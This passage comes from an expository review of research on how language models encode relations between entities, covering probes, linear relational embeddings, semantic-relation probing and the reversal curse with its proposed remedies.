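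These limits apply to the probe, and a model may store the same relations in another form. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, found one such form in the middle layers of two 8-billion-parameter models. Consider the text "Ada was born in Bergen and lives in Oslo. Ben was born in Paris and lives in Rome." A linear readout can recover two numbers from the hidden state for "Rome", 2 for the second person and 2 for the second relation, which together identify one cell in a table of people and relations. Two to five dimensions are enough to encode the cell.

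When Dai and colleagues shifted the relation number, the original answer's score fell and the score of the answer in the new cell rose. Changes along random directions had little or no effect. This is more specific evidence that the model uses the encoded information than the polar probe's steering experiment provides. A table can also record a marriage by listing Dan in Ada's row. But the table's numbers follow the order in which the text introduces people and relations, so the cell for "Rome" doesn't by itself identify Ben or the relation "lives in".

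### Would a correlation of 0.8 be enough to rebuild the graph?

Perfectly ordered distances determine a tree exactly, as Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser*, point out. A correlation of 0.8 doesn't settle whether the links are right. Without types and directions, the full family is the chain Dan, Ada, Ben, Cleo, Oslo, with ten distances between its five entities. Four sets of predicted distances give these scores:

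| Predicted distances | Rank correlation | Links right |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1 | 4 of 4 |
| Linked pairs near, all others equally far | 0.89 | 4 of 4 |
| Linked pairs nearest, otherwise in random order | 0.76 on average | 4 of 4 |
| Exact for a graph where Ben, not Cleo, lives in Oslo | 0.77 | 3 of 4 |

The last two rows have almost the same score, but only one of them gives the right graph.

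Hall Maudslay and colleagues found the same conflict in real vectors. They trained the structural probe's distance function in two ways, once to match all the distances and once to produce the right tree. Training for the tree got more links right in seven of nine languages, by 11 points in English, but training for the distances gave a higher rank correlation in all nine.

In Hewitt and Manning's results, probes with correlations of 0.73 and 0.83 identified 60% and 77% of links correctly. Sentences differ from these small graphs, so this is only a rough guide to what a correlation of 0.8 means for the polar probe. If the polar probe found each link with 75% probability, independently of the others, it would find all the links in a five-link graph only 24% of the time, and it could still get their types or directions wrong.

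A tree can't reproduce a graph with loops, because it leaves out links. Four objects in a square have four links, but a tree that joins them has only three. Reconstructing such a graph would require a cutoff for how close two entities must be to count as linked, and rank correlation doesn't test whether one cutoff works for every graph. The published scores show that hidden states contain much of the graph, but not that it can be rebuilt exactly.

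### Which object is left of which?

The person using a polar probe decides which vector to subtract from which, but a model answering a question has to keep track of this order itself. Song, Paperno and Gatt (2026) studied this in *Who Is Left of Whom?* with questions such as "Is the blue square to the left or right of the green triangle?" The square is the target, the object to be located, and the triangle is the reference. They tested models that accept images, giving them either a picture or a written description of the scene, and the language models on which these were built.

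The correct answer switches between "left" and "right" if the two objects trade places or the question reverses their roles. A model that always answers "left" gets half the questions correct but never both in such a pair. Two of the language models did almost exactly this on artificial scenes. A better model, LLaVA-1.6-Mistral, answered 89% of single questions about photographs correctly, but got both questions correct in only 81% of the pairs with reversed roles and 78% of the pairs with swapped positions.

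Song and colleagues found separate codes for an object's location and its role, which is either the target the question asks about or the reference it is compared with. For location, they averaged the hidden states of objects in the same place, after removing what was typical of each kind of object. The difference between the averages for "right" and "left" gives an axis. If the square is at −1 on this axis and the triangle is at 1, subtracting the reference's position from the target's gives −2 when the question asks about the square and 2 when it asks about the triangle. They also swapped the two objects' location codes where the question mentions them. The highest share of answers this flipped in each model ranged from 75% to 94% with pictures and from 46% to 65% in the language models.

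The role code is the difference between an object's hidden state when it is the target and when it is the reference. Since the target usually comes first, this difference could be a code for word order. Song and colleagues therefore also used questions that begin "Relative to the green triangle", which put the reference first, and averaged over the two phrasings. Weakening the role code reduced the models' preference for the right answer more than changes of equal size in random directions did.

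Strengthening the role signal, using a direction estimated from artificial scenes, increased the share of role-reversed pairs in which both answers were right. This share rose in all nine combinations of model and input tested on photographed scenes. The gains ranged from 0.5 to 8.8 percentage points, with the largest in Pixtral's language model, which rose from 50% to 59%. Some of the original errors must therefore have come from a weak or poorly used role signal rather than missing information about where the objects were.

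### Reading a relation directly or composing it

A relation can also be inferred from separate facts. If a text says that Lina is red and Niko is blue, a probe could look for "different colours" directly, or two probes could read the colours and a program could compare them. Shu compared these methods in *Shared Relations, Specific Choices* (2026), using 512 groups of such texts and GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model.

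With two possible colours, "same colour" is the opposite of exclusive-or, so a linear probe could not read it from a vector that stored only the two colours, each along its own direction. But in the output of the attention module in layer 6, the direct probe was right 84.6% of the time, compared with 78.6% for the composed answer, so GPT-2 must have already combined the colours to some extent. Shu's other measurements support this. The share of the colour-dependent variation in the attention output that was due to the combination of the colours rose from 9% in layer 2 to 49% in layer 6.

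The composed method is at a disadvantage because it needs two readings. If each colour probe is right 88% of the time and their errors are independent, the comparison is right about 79% of the time (0.88² + 0.12²), counting the cases where both probes are wrong but the comparison is still correct.

Shu also used the layer's output to estimate the vectors at the earlier positions where the text states the facts. With these estimates, the composed answer was right every time, while the direct probe was right 87% of the time. But the estimates also depend on the model's derivatives for the whole input, so the perfect score doesn't show that the layer's output alone contains both colours without error. It also doesn't show that GPT-2 compares the colours this way, because Shu's program made the comparison.

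The difference between two entity vectors can't represent a symmetric relation such as "same colour" with a direction of its own, but a single vector that combines information about both entities can. Even then, the direction that encodes the relation may affect the answer differently in different prompts. In Qwen2.5, Shu added the same relation vector at the same strength in two kinds of prompt. In the first kind, it slightly favoured the colour of the person in the question, and in the second, the other person's colour.

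## Can facts learned in training be read from an entity's hidden state?

The prompt "Miles Davis plays the" doesn't mention an instrument, so a language model that continues with "trumpet" must have learned the fact in training. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, studied how models get from the name to the answer. By the middle layers, the hidden state of the name's last token contains many facts about the person, including ones that aren't needed to complete the prompt. For about half of the relations they tested, a single linear map per relation could usually extract the right fact.

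### One linear map per relation

Let $s$ be the hidden state of the name's last token at a middle layer, and let $o$ be the final hidden state, from which the model picks the next token. A linear relational embedding (LRE) replaces all the layers in between with

$$o \approx \beta W s + b$$

Each relation, such as "plays the instrument", has its own matrix $W$ and offset $b$, which should work for every subject. TransE only adds a vector, whereas $W$ can also discard information in $s$, such as Miles Davis's birthplace.

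Hernandez and colleagues calculated the map from the model itself instead of training it. For each of eight example subjects, they calculated how much each entry of $o$ would change if an entry of $s$ changed slightly. $W$ is the average of these eight tables of derivatives, and $b$ is the average of what remains of $o$ after subtracting the table multiplied by $s$. Derivatives describe only small changes, and they underestimated how much $o$ differs between subjects. The factor $\beta$ corrects for this, and was 2.25 for GPT-J, a 2021 model with 6 billion parameters.

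The paper tested 47 relations, using only facts that the model got right. An LRE's faithfulness is the share of new subjects for which it gives the same top token as the full model.

The causality test runs the map backwards. Suppose that $o$ is the final state for Miles Davis ("trumpet") and $o'$ the one for Cat Stevens ("guitar"). The change that should turn one into the other is

$$\Delta s = W^{-1}(o' - o)$$

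The researchers add $\Delta s$ to the hidden state for Miles Davis and check whether the model now outputs "guitar". They invert only the strongest directions of $W$, because where $W$ shrinks a direction to a hundredth, its inverse magnifies any noise in that direction a hundredfold.

The table shows results for GPT-J, with ranges for different wordings of the prompt:

| Relation | Faithfulness | Causality |
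|---|---|---|
| Superlative of an adjective | 92–93% | 96–97% |
| Capital of a country | 84–87% | 92–94% |
| Sport that an athlete plays | 78–81% | 90% |
| Person's occupation | 41–46% | 55–58% |

Across all relations, faithfulness averaged 59% and causality 81%. The edit probably succeeds more often because the later layers still process the edited state, so $\Delta s$ only has to move it far enough in the right direction. Hernandez and colleagues also chose the layer and the number of directions for each relation to maximise causality.

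Linear methods failed almost completely on some relations. GPT-J could name the CEOs of 69 companies, but no linear method matched its answers more than 6% of the time. The methods did worst on relations whose answers are names of people or companies. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that these relations have too many possible answers to be encoded linearly at a single layer.

An LRE can also recover a fact that the model's answer contradicts. When a prompt repeated a falsehood, such as that England's capital is Oslo, GPT-J ranked the true answer first only 2% of the time. The relation's LRE, applied to the hidden state at the subject's last mention, ranked the true answer first 54% of the time.

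### From the name to the answer word

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, trained a linear probe for each relation instead of using derivatives. A model's output layer has a vector for every token in the vocabulary, and each probe was trained to predict the vector for the first token of the right answer. For entities left out of the probe's training data, they then ranked every token in the vocabulary by how close its vector was to the prediction.

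The table gives averages over five language models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. "Start" means the vectors of the name's tokens before the first layer.

| Kind of entity | Entities | MRR, start | MRR, best layer | Hits@1, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 866 | 0.44 | 0.69 | 63% |
| Companies | 1,312 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 52% |
| Buildings | 1,662 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 47% |
| Programming languages | 328 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 48% |
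| Films | 442 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 38% |

With a vocabulary of roughly 100,000 tokens, random guessing would almost never succeed, and the probes also clearly beat a baseline that always gives the most common answer. But a good part of the score is available before the model's layers have processed the name, because names contain clues. Someone called Giuseppe, for example, probably speaks Italian. For people, the layers add 0.25 to the MRR, and this gain is better evidence of learned facts than the full score of 0.69. For programming languages, the gain is only 0.10.

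The choice of relations probably explains some of the differences between rows. For people, the relations were gender, religion, occupation, main language, and the century, city and country of birth, most of which have few possible answers. The film relations included the director, producer, screenwriter and lead actor. Their answers are names of people, which were also the hardest answers for LREs.

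Ravfogel and colleagues had used the language model Claude to compile these facts, so they repeated the test on T-REx, a dataset that links Wikipedia text to Wikidata triples. For each model, they kept only the facts it had learned. In three models, the probes ranked the right token first for 53% to 55% of the facts, while always guessing the most common answer would have been right for 14% to 18%. The probes' accuracy was about 85% for languages spoken and 30% to 40% for place of birth.

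### How one vector could hold many facts

Ravfogel and colleagues also propose that models store facts about an entity in that entity's vector, and that a small network only has to select the right one. In an older account, the model's weights work as a lookup table with an entry for each combination of subject and relation.

Suppose that every entity has a code made up of 1s and −1s, with (1, 1) for Ben and (1, −1) for Dan. Ada's vector consists of one block per relation: her child's code, then her husband's, which gives (1, 1, 1, −1). To answer a question, the network applies the same formula to every entry $v$:

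$$\max(0,\; v - f) - \max(0,\; -v - f)$$

For the block that the question asks about, $f$ is 0 and the formula returns $v$. For all other blocks, $f$ is at least 2 and the formula returns 0, because $v$ is always between −1 and 1. If the question is about Ada's husband, only (1, −1) remains, which is Dan.

For $N$ entities and $R$ relations with one answer each, they prove that $6R\log_2 N + 1$ dimensions are enough. With 4,096 entities and 16 relations, that is 1,153 dimensions for 65,536 facts. Doubling the number of entities adds only six dimensions per relation. Total storage still grows with the number of facts, because every new entity needs its own vector, but the network that reads the vectors stays small.

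To see whether training finds such a solution, they taught random facts to small single-layer transformers. With 16 relations, 128 dimensions were enough for perfect recall. When they fixed the entity vectors at random values, so that the rest of the network had to store the facts, perfect recall took 512 dimensions. They then replaced all the facts with new ones, calculated entity vectors to match, and left the rest of the network unchanged. Without further training, it answered many questions about the new facts correctly, which a lookup table could not do.

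Networks that were too small also made errors that fit this account. A network with 48 dimensions got 59% of the facts right, and 84% of its wrong answers came from other facts about the same subject, such as the name of Ada's child when asked for her husband. In a network with fixed vectors and similar accuracy, only 39% of the errors were of this kind.

Questions that chain facts, such as "Who is the mother of Ada's husband?", are harder. To answer them in one pass, a network needs either a large lookup table or a block for every possible chain. With 16 relations, that means 256 blocks for two-step chains and 4,096 for three-step chains. If the network outputs each intermediate answer, it can then look up that entity's vector, so the blocks for single facts are enough.

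This experimental evidence comes from small artificial networks. In the large language models, Ravfogel and colleagues showed only that linear probes can read many answers from the hidden states, as their account predicts. They didn't test whether these models select answers the way the small networks do.

### The relation, or just "some country"?

An LRE for "capital of" might return a country's capital, or any city that the model associates with the country. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues, 2025) looks for such confusions by applying each relation's map to the subjects of all the other relations.

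Many maps were interchangeable. The maps for the typical gender of an occupation, a university degree and a character trait all scored about 65% on one another's subjects, and the occupation map scored higher on traits than the trait map did. Maps that return a country formed another interchangeable group. Christ and colleagues conclude that LREs mostly extract broad properties, such as "country" or "gender", from many kinds of subject.

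Other overlaps come from spelling. The map for a word's first letter worked well on superlatives, probably because a superlative often starts with the same token as its adjective, as with "tallest" and "tall". The high scores for superlatives in GPT-J may therefore reflect copying more than grammar.

This overlap makes the maps easy to compress. The 47 matrices for GPT-J have 788 million entries in total. Christ and colleagues replaced them with a shared model of less than a million parameters. It was trained on the true answers and scored much higher than LREs taken from derivatives. But on new facts from a larger set of 79 relations, the shared model got only 42% right, compared with 30% for always giving the relation's most common answer, and it failed to beat that baseline on 30 of the 79 relations. It could produce a working map for a new relation only if the training set contained a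 near-equivalent. Arithmetic was an exception, since after training on relations such as "plus 6", the model got 96% right on new arithmetic relations.

The LREs that Christ and colleagues computed from derivatives averaged 41%, while Hernandez and colleagues reported 59% for the same model and relations. Different scoring is one possible cause. Christ and colleagues compared the LREs' outputs with the true answers, although GPT-J itself gets only about half of the factual ones right. Hernandez and colleagues left out the facts it got wrong.

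Swapping whole maps can't distinguish two relations that usually have the same answer. The capital of most countries is also the largest city, so a map for one relation will usually give the right answer for the other, even if it is specific to its own relation. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses 22 countries where the two differ, such as Turkey. It splits each LRE into a constant part, which is the same for every subject, and a part that depends on the subject $s$, then combines the constant part of one relation with the subject part of the other. It does the same with an athlete's sport and playing position.

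| Constant from | Subjects | Right with own subject part | Right with the other relation's subject part | Right with the constant alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 22 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Largest city | 22 | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| Playing position | 24 | 19 | 21 | 7 |
| Sport | 24 | 22 | 21 | 6 |

The constant seems to encode the relation type. Suppose the subject part for Turkey gives Ankara and Istanbul 3 points each, and the constant for "capital" gives every capital city 1 point. Ankara then scores highest, with 4 points. With the constant alone, Ankara would tie with every other capital.

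An LRE can therefore distinguish closely related relations, though not reliably. The map for capitals failed on 10 of the 22 countries, although the model itself answered correctly for all of them. The experiment also helps explain why Christ and colleagues found so many interchangeable maps. Much of what a map extracts depends on the subject, and the relation mainly determines which kind of answer ranks highest.

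### Predicting the score without the relation

If the subject part contributes most to an LRE's output, we should be able to tell which relations will suit an LRE without looking at the relation. Rohweder and colleagues tested this with a method they call the entity lens. It uses derivatives in the same way as an LRE, but takes them from a neutral prompt such as "Norway is known for" and leaves out the constant. Applied to an entity's hidden state, it ranks words that the model associates with the entity. For each relation, they recorded how high the model's own answers appeared in this ranking.

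In OLMo-3-7B, these ranks predicted faithfulness well across 28 relations (rank correlation 0.74). In six other models, the correlation was between 0.43 and 0.69. In Qwen3-8B, converting the hidden state directly into words with the output layer predicted faithfulness better than the lens did (0.79 compared with 0.66).

Rohweder and colleagues suggest that a linear map works when the answer is already prominent among the model's associations with the entity. When OLMo wrote freely, it mentioned the country 96% of the time for cities and the father 11% of the time for people. Faithfulness was 87.5% for capitals and 7.5% for fathers. The link is only a correlation. The lens and the LRE also both rely on derivatives of the same model, so both may fail where derivatives are a poor guide.

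The number of possible answers also matters. LREs did better than the lens predicted for a name's gender and a landmark's continent, which have only a few possible answers, and worse for fathers, mothers and CEOs, where almost every subject has a different answer. This fits the explanation Hernandez and colleagues gave for the failures in their own tests. It also means that "parent of", the main relation in a family graph, is among the hardest for LREs.

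### Shared first words and mistaken identities

LRE tests usually check only the first token of an answer. In the standard dataset, 29 of the 69 university names begin with "University", and the model answered "University" for 54 of 91 people. A map that gave this answer for everyone would be 59% faithful without any information about where a person studied. Rohweder and colleagues found that 61% of the mothers' names and 58% of the fathers' names share a first token with another answer to the same question. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) also warns that a repeated default answer can inflate faithfulness.

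The other fault is that the hidden state may represent a different entity. For the actor Barry Sobel, the lens returned words such as "Jewish" and "Israel", which suit the rabbi Henry Sobel. For a star called rho01 Cnc, it returned "machining" and "manufacturing", because CNC is also short for computer numerical control of machine tools. A wrong answer about the star's constellation might therefore come from a failure to recognise the star.

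These faults may be one reason why the lens gives little information about individual facts. The median within-relation rank correlation between the lens and the LRE was only 0.24, and the correlation for universities was −0.40.

### Synonyms, opposites and kinds

Relations between words, such as synonymy, are another kind of knowledge from training. Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, put pairs of words from WordNet into neutral sentences such as "Consider A and B together" and averaged the hidden states of all the tokens. A linear probe then had to choose between five kinds of pair, so guessing would give 20%. No word appeared in both the training and the test data. The table shows accuracy at the best layer:

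| Kind of pair | Pythia-70M | GPT-2 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposites (happy, sad) | 68% | 73% | 98% |
| Second word more specific (dog, beagle) | 58% | 64% | 84% |
| Second word more general (dog, animal) | 54% | 56% | 75% |
| Synonyms (happy, joyful) | 49% | 54% | 74% |
| Unrelated (dog, table) | 55% | 68% | 93% |

The second and third rows show the same relation in opposite directions, so Llama's hidden states must contain information about direction. The four relations had the same order of difficulty in all three models, which suggests that the order comes from the relations or the data rather than from a particular model.

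Keeping a probe's training words out of its test set is important. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (Cao, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2020 test of whether BERT represents "is a" relations. The probe was over 90% accurate when it had seen one word of each pair in training, but below 60% when both words were new (guessing gives 50%).

Diera and Scherp also looked for sparse autoencoder features behind each relation. In Llama, adding the features for "more general" to an unrelated pair easily made the probe predict that relation, but removing them from a real example had little effect, probably because the model stores the information in several places. For "more specific", both adding and removing the features changed the probe's prediction. Diera and Scherp didn't check whether these changes also affected the model's own answers.

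Cao and colleagues studied six relations, including part-whole relations, in three kinds of language model. They tested whether words with a given relation to a target word occupy a distinct region, and whether the vectors reflect properties of the relation such as symmetry. One-way relations such as "is a" had fairly distinct regions. The vectors encoded the logical properties of these relations only moderately well, but better than those of symmetric relations.

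This does not necessarily contradict Diera and Scherp's finding that opposites, a symmetric relation, are the easiest, because the studies measured different things. A probe can recognise "happy, sad" as opposites and still get "sad, happy" wrong, which would be a success in one test and a failure in the other. Cao and colleagues' symmetric relations also include synonyms, which were the hardest in Diera and Scherp's study.

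Whether two words are synonyms depends heavily on context, since "coach" means "bus" only in some sentences. A neutral prompt doesn't settle which meaning applies, and a real sentence can influence the hidden state too much. Cao and colleagues cite a 2021 study that put "coach", "bus" and "bicycle" into the same sentence about going to the airport. BERT placed the two synonyms closer together than the words with different meanings in fewer than half of such cases. Cao and colleagues also found that the word itself contributed more in the model that reads from left to right, while the context contributed more in the other two models.

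Part-whole relations may not have a single direction. Another cited study found a common direction only within certain categories, such as vehicles and mammals.

### Changing the method and the question

A relation may be linearly encoded even when an LRE fails on it. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (Valer, Gresele and colleagues, 2026) compared LREs with a linear probe trained to reproduce the probability a model gives each possible answer. The subjects were whole sentences instead of entities, and the questions were about a sentence's language, tense and truth, and whether it expresses an opinion. LREs came close to the trained probe only on truth. On tense, the trained probe matched Llama 3.1's answers with an F1 score of 0.95, while the LRE failed.

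The trained probe learned from thousands of sentences, while an LRE uses derivatives at a few examples. The two methods also needed different prompts. Valer and colleagues also found that LREs are very sensitive to settings such as $\beta$.

A probe can accurately predict a model's answers even when those answers are wrong. On opinions, the probe's F1 score was 0.88 against Llama's answers but only 0.63 against the correct labels, because Llama was often wrong.

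Valer and colleagues then changed the wording of the questions. Asking for "True or False", "Valid or Invalid" or "Yes or No" made little difference to the probe for Llama but a large difference for Gemma 2, especially in the early layers. When the question was which language a sentence was in, asking it in Italian instead of English lowered the score by 7 points for Llama, and asking it in Italian or Spanish lowered the score by about 12 points for Gemma 2.

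Hernandez and colleagues had found that wording hardly matters, with differences of at most 5 points. Much of this disagreement comes from the choice of model, since Llama was also stable on truth. Gemma has 2 billion parameters, compared with Llama's 8 billion, and was much worse at identifying languages. Valer and colleagues also changed the prompt more, replacing the possible answers or the language of the question, while Hernandez and colleagues only rephrased an English prompt.

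### Reading the relation type from attention heads

The methods for entities all start from a known relation and look for the object. Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, instead tried to read the relation type while a model was producing the object. They gave the model a text with the two names blanked out and asked it to fill them in. Just before it wrote the second name, they recorded what each attention head (one of several units in an attention module) added to the hidden state.

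With five examples of each relation, a linear probe on these contributions distinguished five relation types with 90% to 91% accuracy. On the combined output of all heads, accuracy was 75% to 87%. But the text expresses the relation, as in "mother of", so the probe may be detecting the prompt's wording instead of knowledge from training. When the probe received only what the heads had taken from the first name, accuracy fell to about 65%. Even this information doesn't come purely from training, because the model had read the whole text before writing the name.

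With 16 relation types, the average F1 score was between 67% and 72%, depending on the model. In the largest model, the F1 score was 99% for the constellation of a star but only 40% for "part of".

The probe was less precise for relations with many possible objects, which were also hard for LREs, and for pairs of entities that tended to have several relations at once. If Ada and Dan are both married and business partners, the model may represent both links when it writes Dan's name, but the dataset counts only one as correct. The probe did better on relations whose example texts used similar words, so it could have relied on those words. Popovič and Färber checked which words influenced it and found clear signs of this reliance in only 5% to 8% of the errors.

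## Does a model that has learned a fact also hold it in reverse?

Given the knowledge graph triple (Ada, parent of, Ben), a program can look up both Ben's parent and Ada's child. A language model that learns the same fact from a sentence often gives only one of these answers. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) documented this failure, and researchers still disagree about its cause.

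### Facts about invented celebrities

Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on sentences about fictional people. The name came first in 30 facts, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and the description came first in 30 others. Each fact was written in 30 different ways. They then asked the model new questions that included either the name or the description and required the other as the answer.

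| Order in training | Right answers, same order | Right answers, reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% is low partly because descriptions are harder to match word for word than names.

In all four sizes of GPT-3, the right name was no more probable than a random name from the data. Larger models, more data and 30 extra facts stated in both orders didn't help.

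In 2023, GPT-4 showed a similar gap on questions about real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. This evidence is weaker because the researchers didn't know how often GPT-4's training text stated these facts in each order.

When the fact was in the prompt, GPT-3 reversed it with 97% to 100% accuracy. The model's attention modules can find the description in the prompt and copy the name next to it, whether the name comes before or after the description. A fact learned in training remains only as changes to the model's weights, so there is no sentence to copy from.

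Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, derive these changes for a simplified one-layer transformer. Let $W_{yx}$ be how strongly $x$ in the input supports $y$ as the answer. Training on "Ada's child is Ben" raises $W_{\text{Ben},\text{Ada}}$. To answer the reverse question, "Who is Ben's parent?", the model would need $W_{\text{Ada},\text{Ben}}$ to be higher than the entries for other possible parents. Training leaves all of these entries equal because Ada's name comes first in the sentence, so the model never has to predict it from Ben's.

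### Word order or inverse relations?

Another possible explanation is that the model hasn't learned that "child of" is the inverse of "parent of". If the training text says "Ada is the parent of Ben", there are four ways to ask about it:

| | Trained order (answer: Ben) | Reverse order (answer: Ada) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained relation | Ada is the parent of whom? | Who is the parent of Ben? |
| Inverse relation | Who is the child of Ada? | Ben is the child of whom? |

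The questions on the right should be hard for the model if word order is the problem, and those in the bottom row should be hard if the model handles inverse relations poorly.

Zhu, Liu and colleagues tested this on small models trained from scratch on text about invented people in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026). For most groups of people, the text stated each family relation in both directions, so the models could learn how "father" and "son" are connected. For 500 test groups, it stated each relation in only one direction.

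With suitable training, the models correctly answered over 95% of the inverse-relation questions in the trained order. They did far worse in the reverse order, whichever relation the question used. Symmetric relations such as "friend" showed a similar drop, although they have no separate inverse to learn. The gap almost disappeared for people's jobs, which the training text stated in both orders. Zhu and colleagues conclude that word order is the main cause of the drop.

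The results are clear for these models, but the text came from a few sentence templates and covered few relations. The models did worse on reversed questions even when the fact was in the prompt. GPT-3 had almost no trouble with those questions, so the results may not generalize well to larger models.

### Models that fill in gaps

If word order is the cause, training a model to predict words from what comes after them should help. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) gave early evidence for this. GLM, a model trained to fill in gaps, got about 80% on a reversed task on which Llama got 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues instead trained models on each text twice, the second time in reverse but with names intact.

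Diffusion language models learn to restore randomly hidden words in a text from the words on both sides, and they don't write from left to right. When Zhu and colleagues trained one on facts about their invented people, it did about equally well in both orders.

This is less obvious than it sounds. Hiding "Ada" in "Ada is the mother of Ben" trains the model to predict Ada from a name on the right of the gap. In "Ben's mother is Ada", the name is on the left. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, explain why the training carries over. In a one-layer model, a word $B$ at position $j$ adds this amount to the score of answer $A$ for a gap at position $i$:

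$$\alpha_{ij}\, Y_{AB}$$

The association $Y_{AB}$ plays the same role as $W_{yx}$ above. Only the attention weight $\alpha_{ij}$ depends on position, not the association. Filling the gap before "Ben" strengthens $Y_{\text{Ada},\text{Ben}}$, which the model can reuse when the gap comes after "Ben", as long as the attention weight on "Ben" is still large enough.

To test this, Jeon and colleagues trained one-layer models on pairs of symbols that always came in the same order. The diffusion models got 34% to 56% right in the reverse order, depending on the length of the text, while left-to-right models got 0%. They then changed only how the diffusion model marks word positions. Reverse accuracy on the shortest texts fell from 43% to 12% with a method that mixes the position into each word's vector, which makes the association depend on position too. It rose to 99.8% with a method that only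 adds a distance term to the attention scores. The theory doesn't cover how a model learns that "child of" is the inverse of "parent of".

That gap matters in larger diffusion models. He, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DiffER*, trained LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, on sentences of the form "Ben's parent is Ada" and on questions of the form "Ben's parent is whom?" They then asked about the same facts in four ways:

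| Question | Answer | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Who is Ben's parent? | Ada | 92% |
| Whose child is Ben? | Ada | 24% |
| Whose parent is Ada? | Ben | 25% |
| Who is Ada's child? | Ben | 47% |

The order of the names can't explain the second row, since Ben's name still comes before Ada's. The form of the question probably matters a lot. "Who is Ada's child?" has the same form as "Who is Ben's parent?", and it was the easiest of the other three questions. When He and colleagues trained the model on "Ada's child is whom?" instead, it got 48% right on "Who is Ben's parent?" and at most 12% on the two "whose" questions. Much of the drop may therefore come from training on a single form of question.

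In about 27% of the errors, the model had broken up a multi-token name. Hiding whole names during training and adding some reversed facts raised the figure in the last row of the table only slightly, from 47% to 50%.

### One entity, two representations

Left-to-right models can learn to reverse facts if each entity has a single vector. In *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025), Wang and Sun replaced names with one learned vector per entity, as in a knowledge graph embedding. They trained ordinary left-to-right transformers on many facts in both directions and on others in only one. On the reverse facts left out of training, the models reached a mean reciprocal rank (MRR) of 0.81 to 0.98.

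Wang and Sun suggest that names cause the failure in two ways. A model builds a representation of a person in its lower layers when it reads the name and in its upper layers when it is about to write the name, and nothing ensures that the two representations match. Similar names also activate some of the same parts of the network, so learning about one person alters what the model stores about another.

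This account is compatible with the evidence on word order. Order may matter because an entity has one representation as input and another as output.

Ma and colleagues found that name length matters as well. They taught a small Llama model about 100 invented couples and added sentences such as "The name of Bob is Bob" and "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice". None of these sentences states that Bob's wife is Alice, yet accuracy on questions like "Who is Bob's wife?" rose from almost zero to about 50%. Accuracy was nearly 100% when single-token numbers replaced the names, but only 10% for three-token names. The model also tended to learn a shortcut, answering that Bob's wife is Bob.

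### A family graph in the hidden states

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied the hidden states of models that avoided the reversal curse in *Bilinear Representation Mitigates Reversal Curse and Enables Consistent Model Editing*. They invented 1,000 families of ten people, linked by eight relations such as husband, mother and son. The training text gave every fact about half the families. For the other half, it left out who is whose father or mother, which a reader could work out from the remaining facts.

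Researchers trained 27 left-to-right models with different amounts of weight decay, a penalty that pulls the weights towards zero. All 27 learned the training facts perfectly. None of the models with little weight decay could reliably supply the missing parents. Some of those with more weight decay also failed, but others got almost every answer right.

The training text may have made reversal easier than it was in Berglund and colleagues' test. Each family's facts formed one document, and the models read it with the sentences in 1,000 different orders. So even in the families with missing facts, a child's name often came before the father's, though never within the same sentence.

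Kim and colleagues compared three probes on a model that had escaped the curse and one that hadn't:

- **Linear:** a linear relational embedding, calculated from the model's derivatives.
- **Translational:** the average difference between the object's hidden state and the subject's, added to a new subject as in TransE.
- **Bilinear:** a matrix $M_r$ for each relation, fitted so that the score below is 1 for true triples and 0 for false ones.

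$$f_r(s, o) = s^\top M_r\, o$$

Suppose Ada's hidden state is (1, 0), Ben's is (0, 1), and the matrix $M$ for "parent of" has a 1 in the top right corner and zeros elsewhere. The score $s^\top M o$ is 1 for "Ada is Ben's parent" and 0 for "Ben is Ada's parent". Because $s^\top M o = o^\top M^\top s$, flipping the matrix along its diagonal turns "parent of" into "child of". DistMult allows non-zero numbers only on the diagonal, so flipping the matrix changes nothing and both directions get the same score.

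The researchers tested the probes on families whose facts were all in the training text. Each relation has three possible answers per family, so a probe that recognised the family and the relation but ignored the subject would be right a third of the time. In the model that avoided the reversal curse, the bilinear probe reached over 95% in the middle layers, while the other two probes averaged about a third or less. In the other model, all three probes did badly.

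The bilinear probe had an advantage because it fitted about 800,000 numbers per relation, while the translational probe only took an average. A trained linear map might also have done better than one calculated from derivatives, as it did in Valer and colleagues' tests. But the bilinear probe's larger capacity can't explain why it succeeded on one model and failed on the other. Both models could answer every question about these families, so the difference is in how they store the facts.

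The matrices also reflected how family relations are connected. The flipped matrix for "husband" worked for "wife", and multiplying the matrices for "husband" and "mother" gave one that worked for "father". Neither operation worked in the model that still had the reversal curse. It is still unknown whether large language models trained on ordinary text contain such a structure.

### Two entries for one fact

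Models that answer in both directions don't necessarily connect the two answers. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) studied two kinds of training that reduce the reversal curse. One was ordinary gap-filling, as in BERT. The other kept a left-to-right model but put a copy of each sentence, with some words hidden, before the full sentence. The model could then use the rest of the sentence to predict the hidden words.

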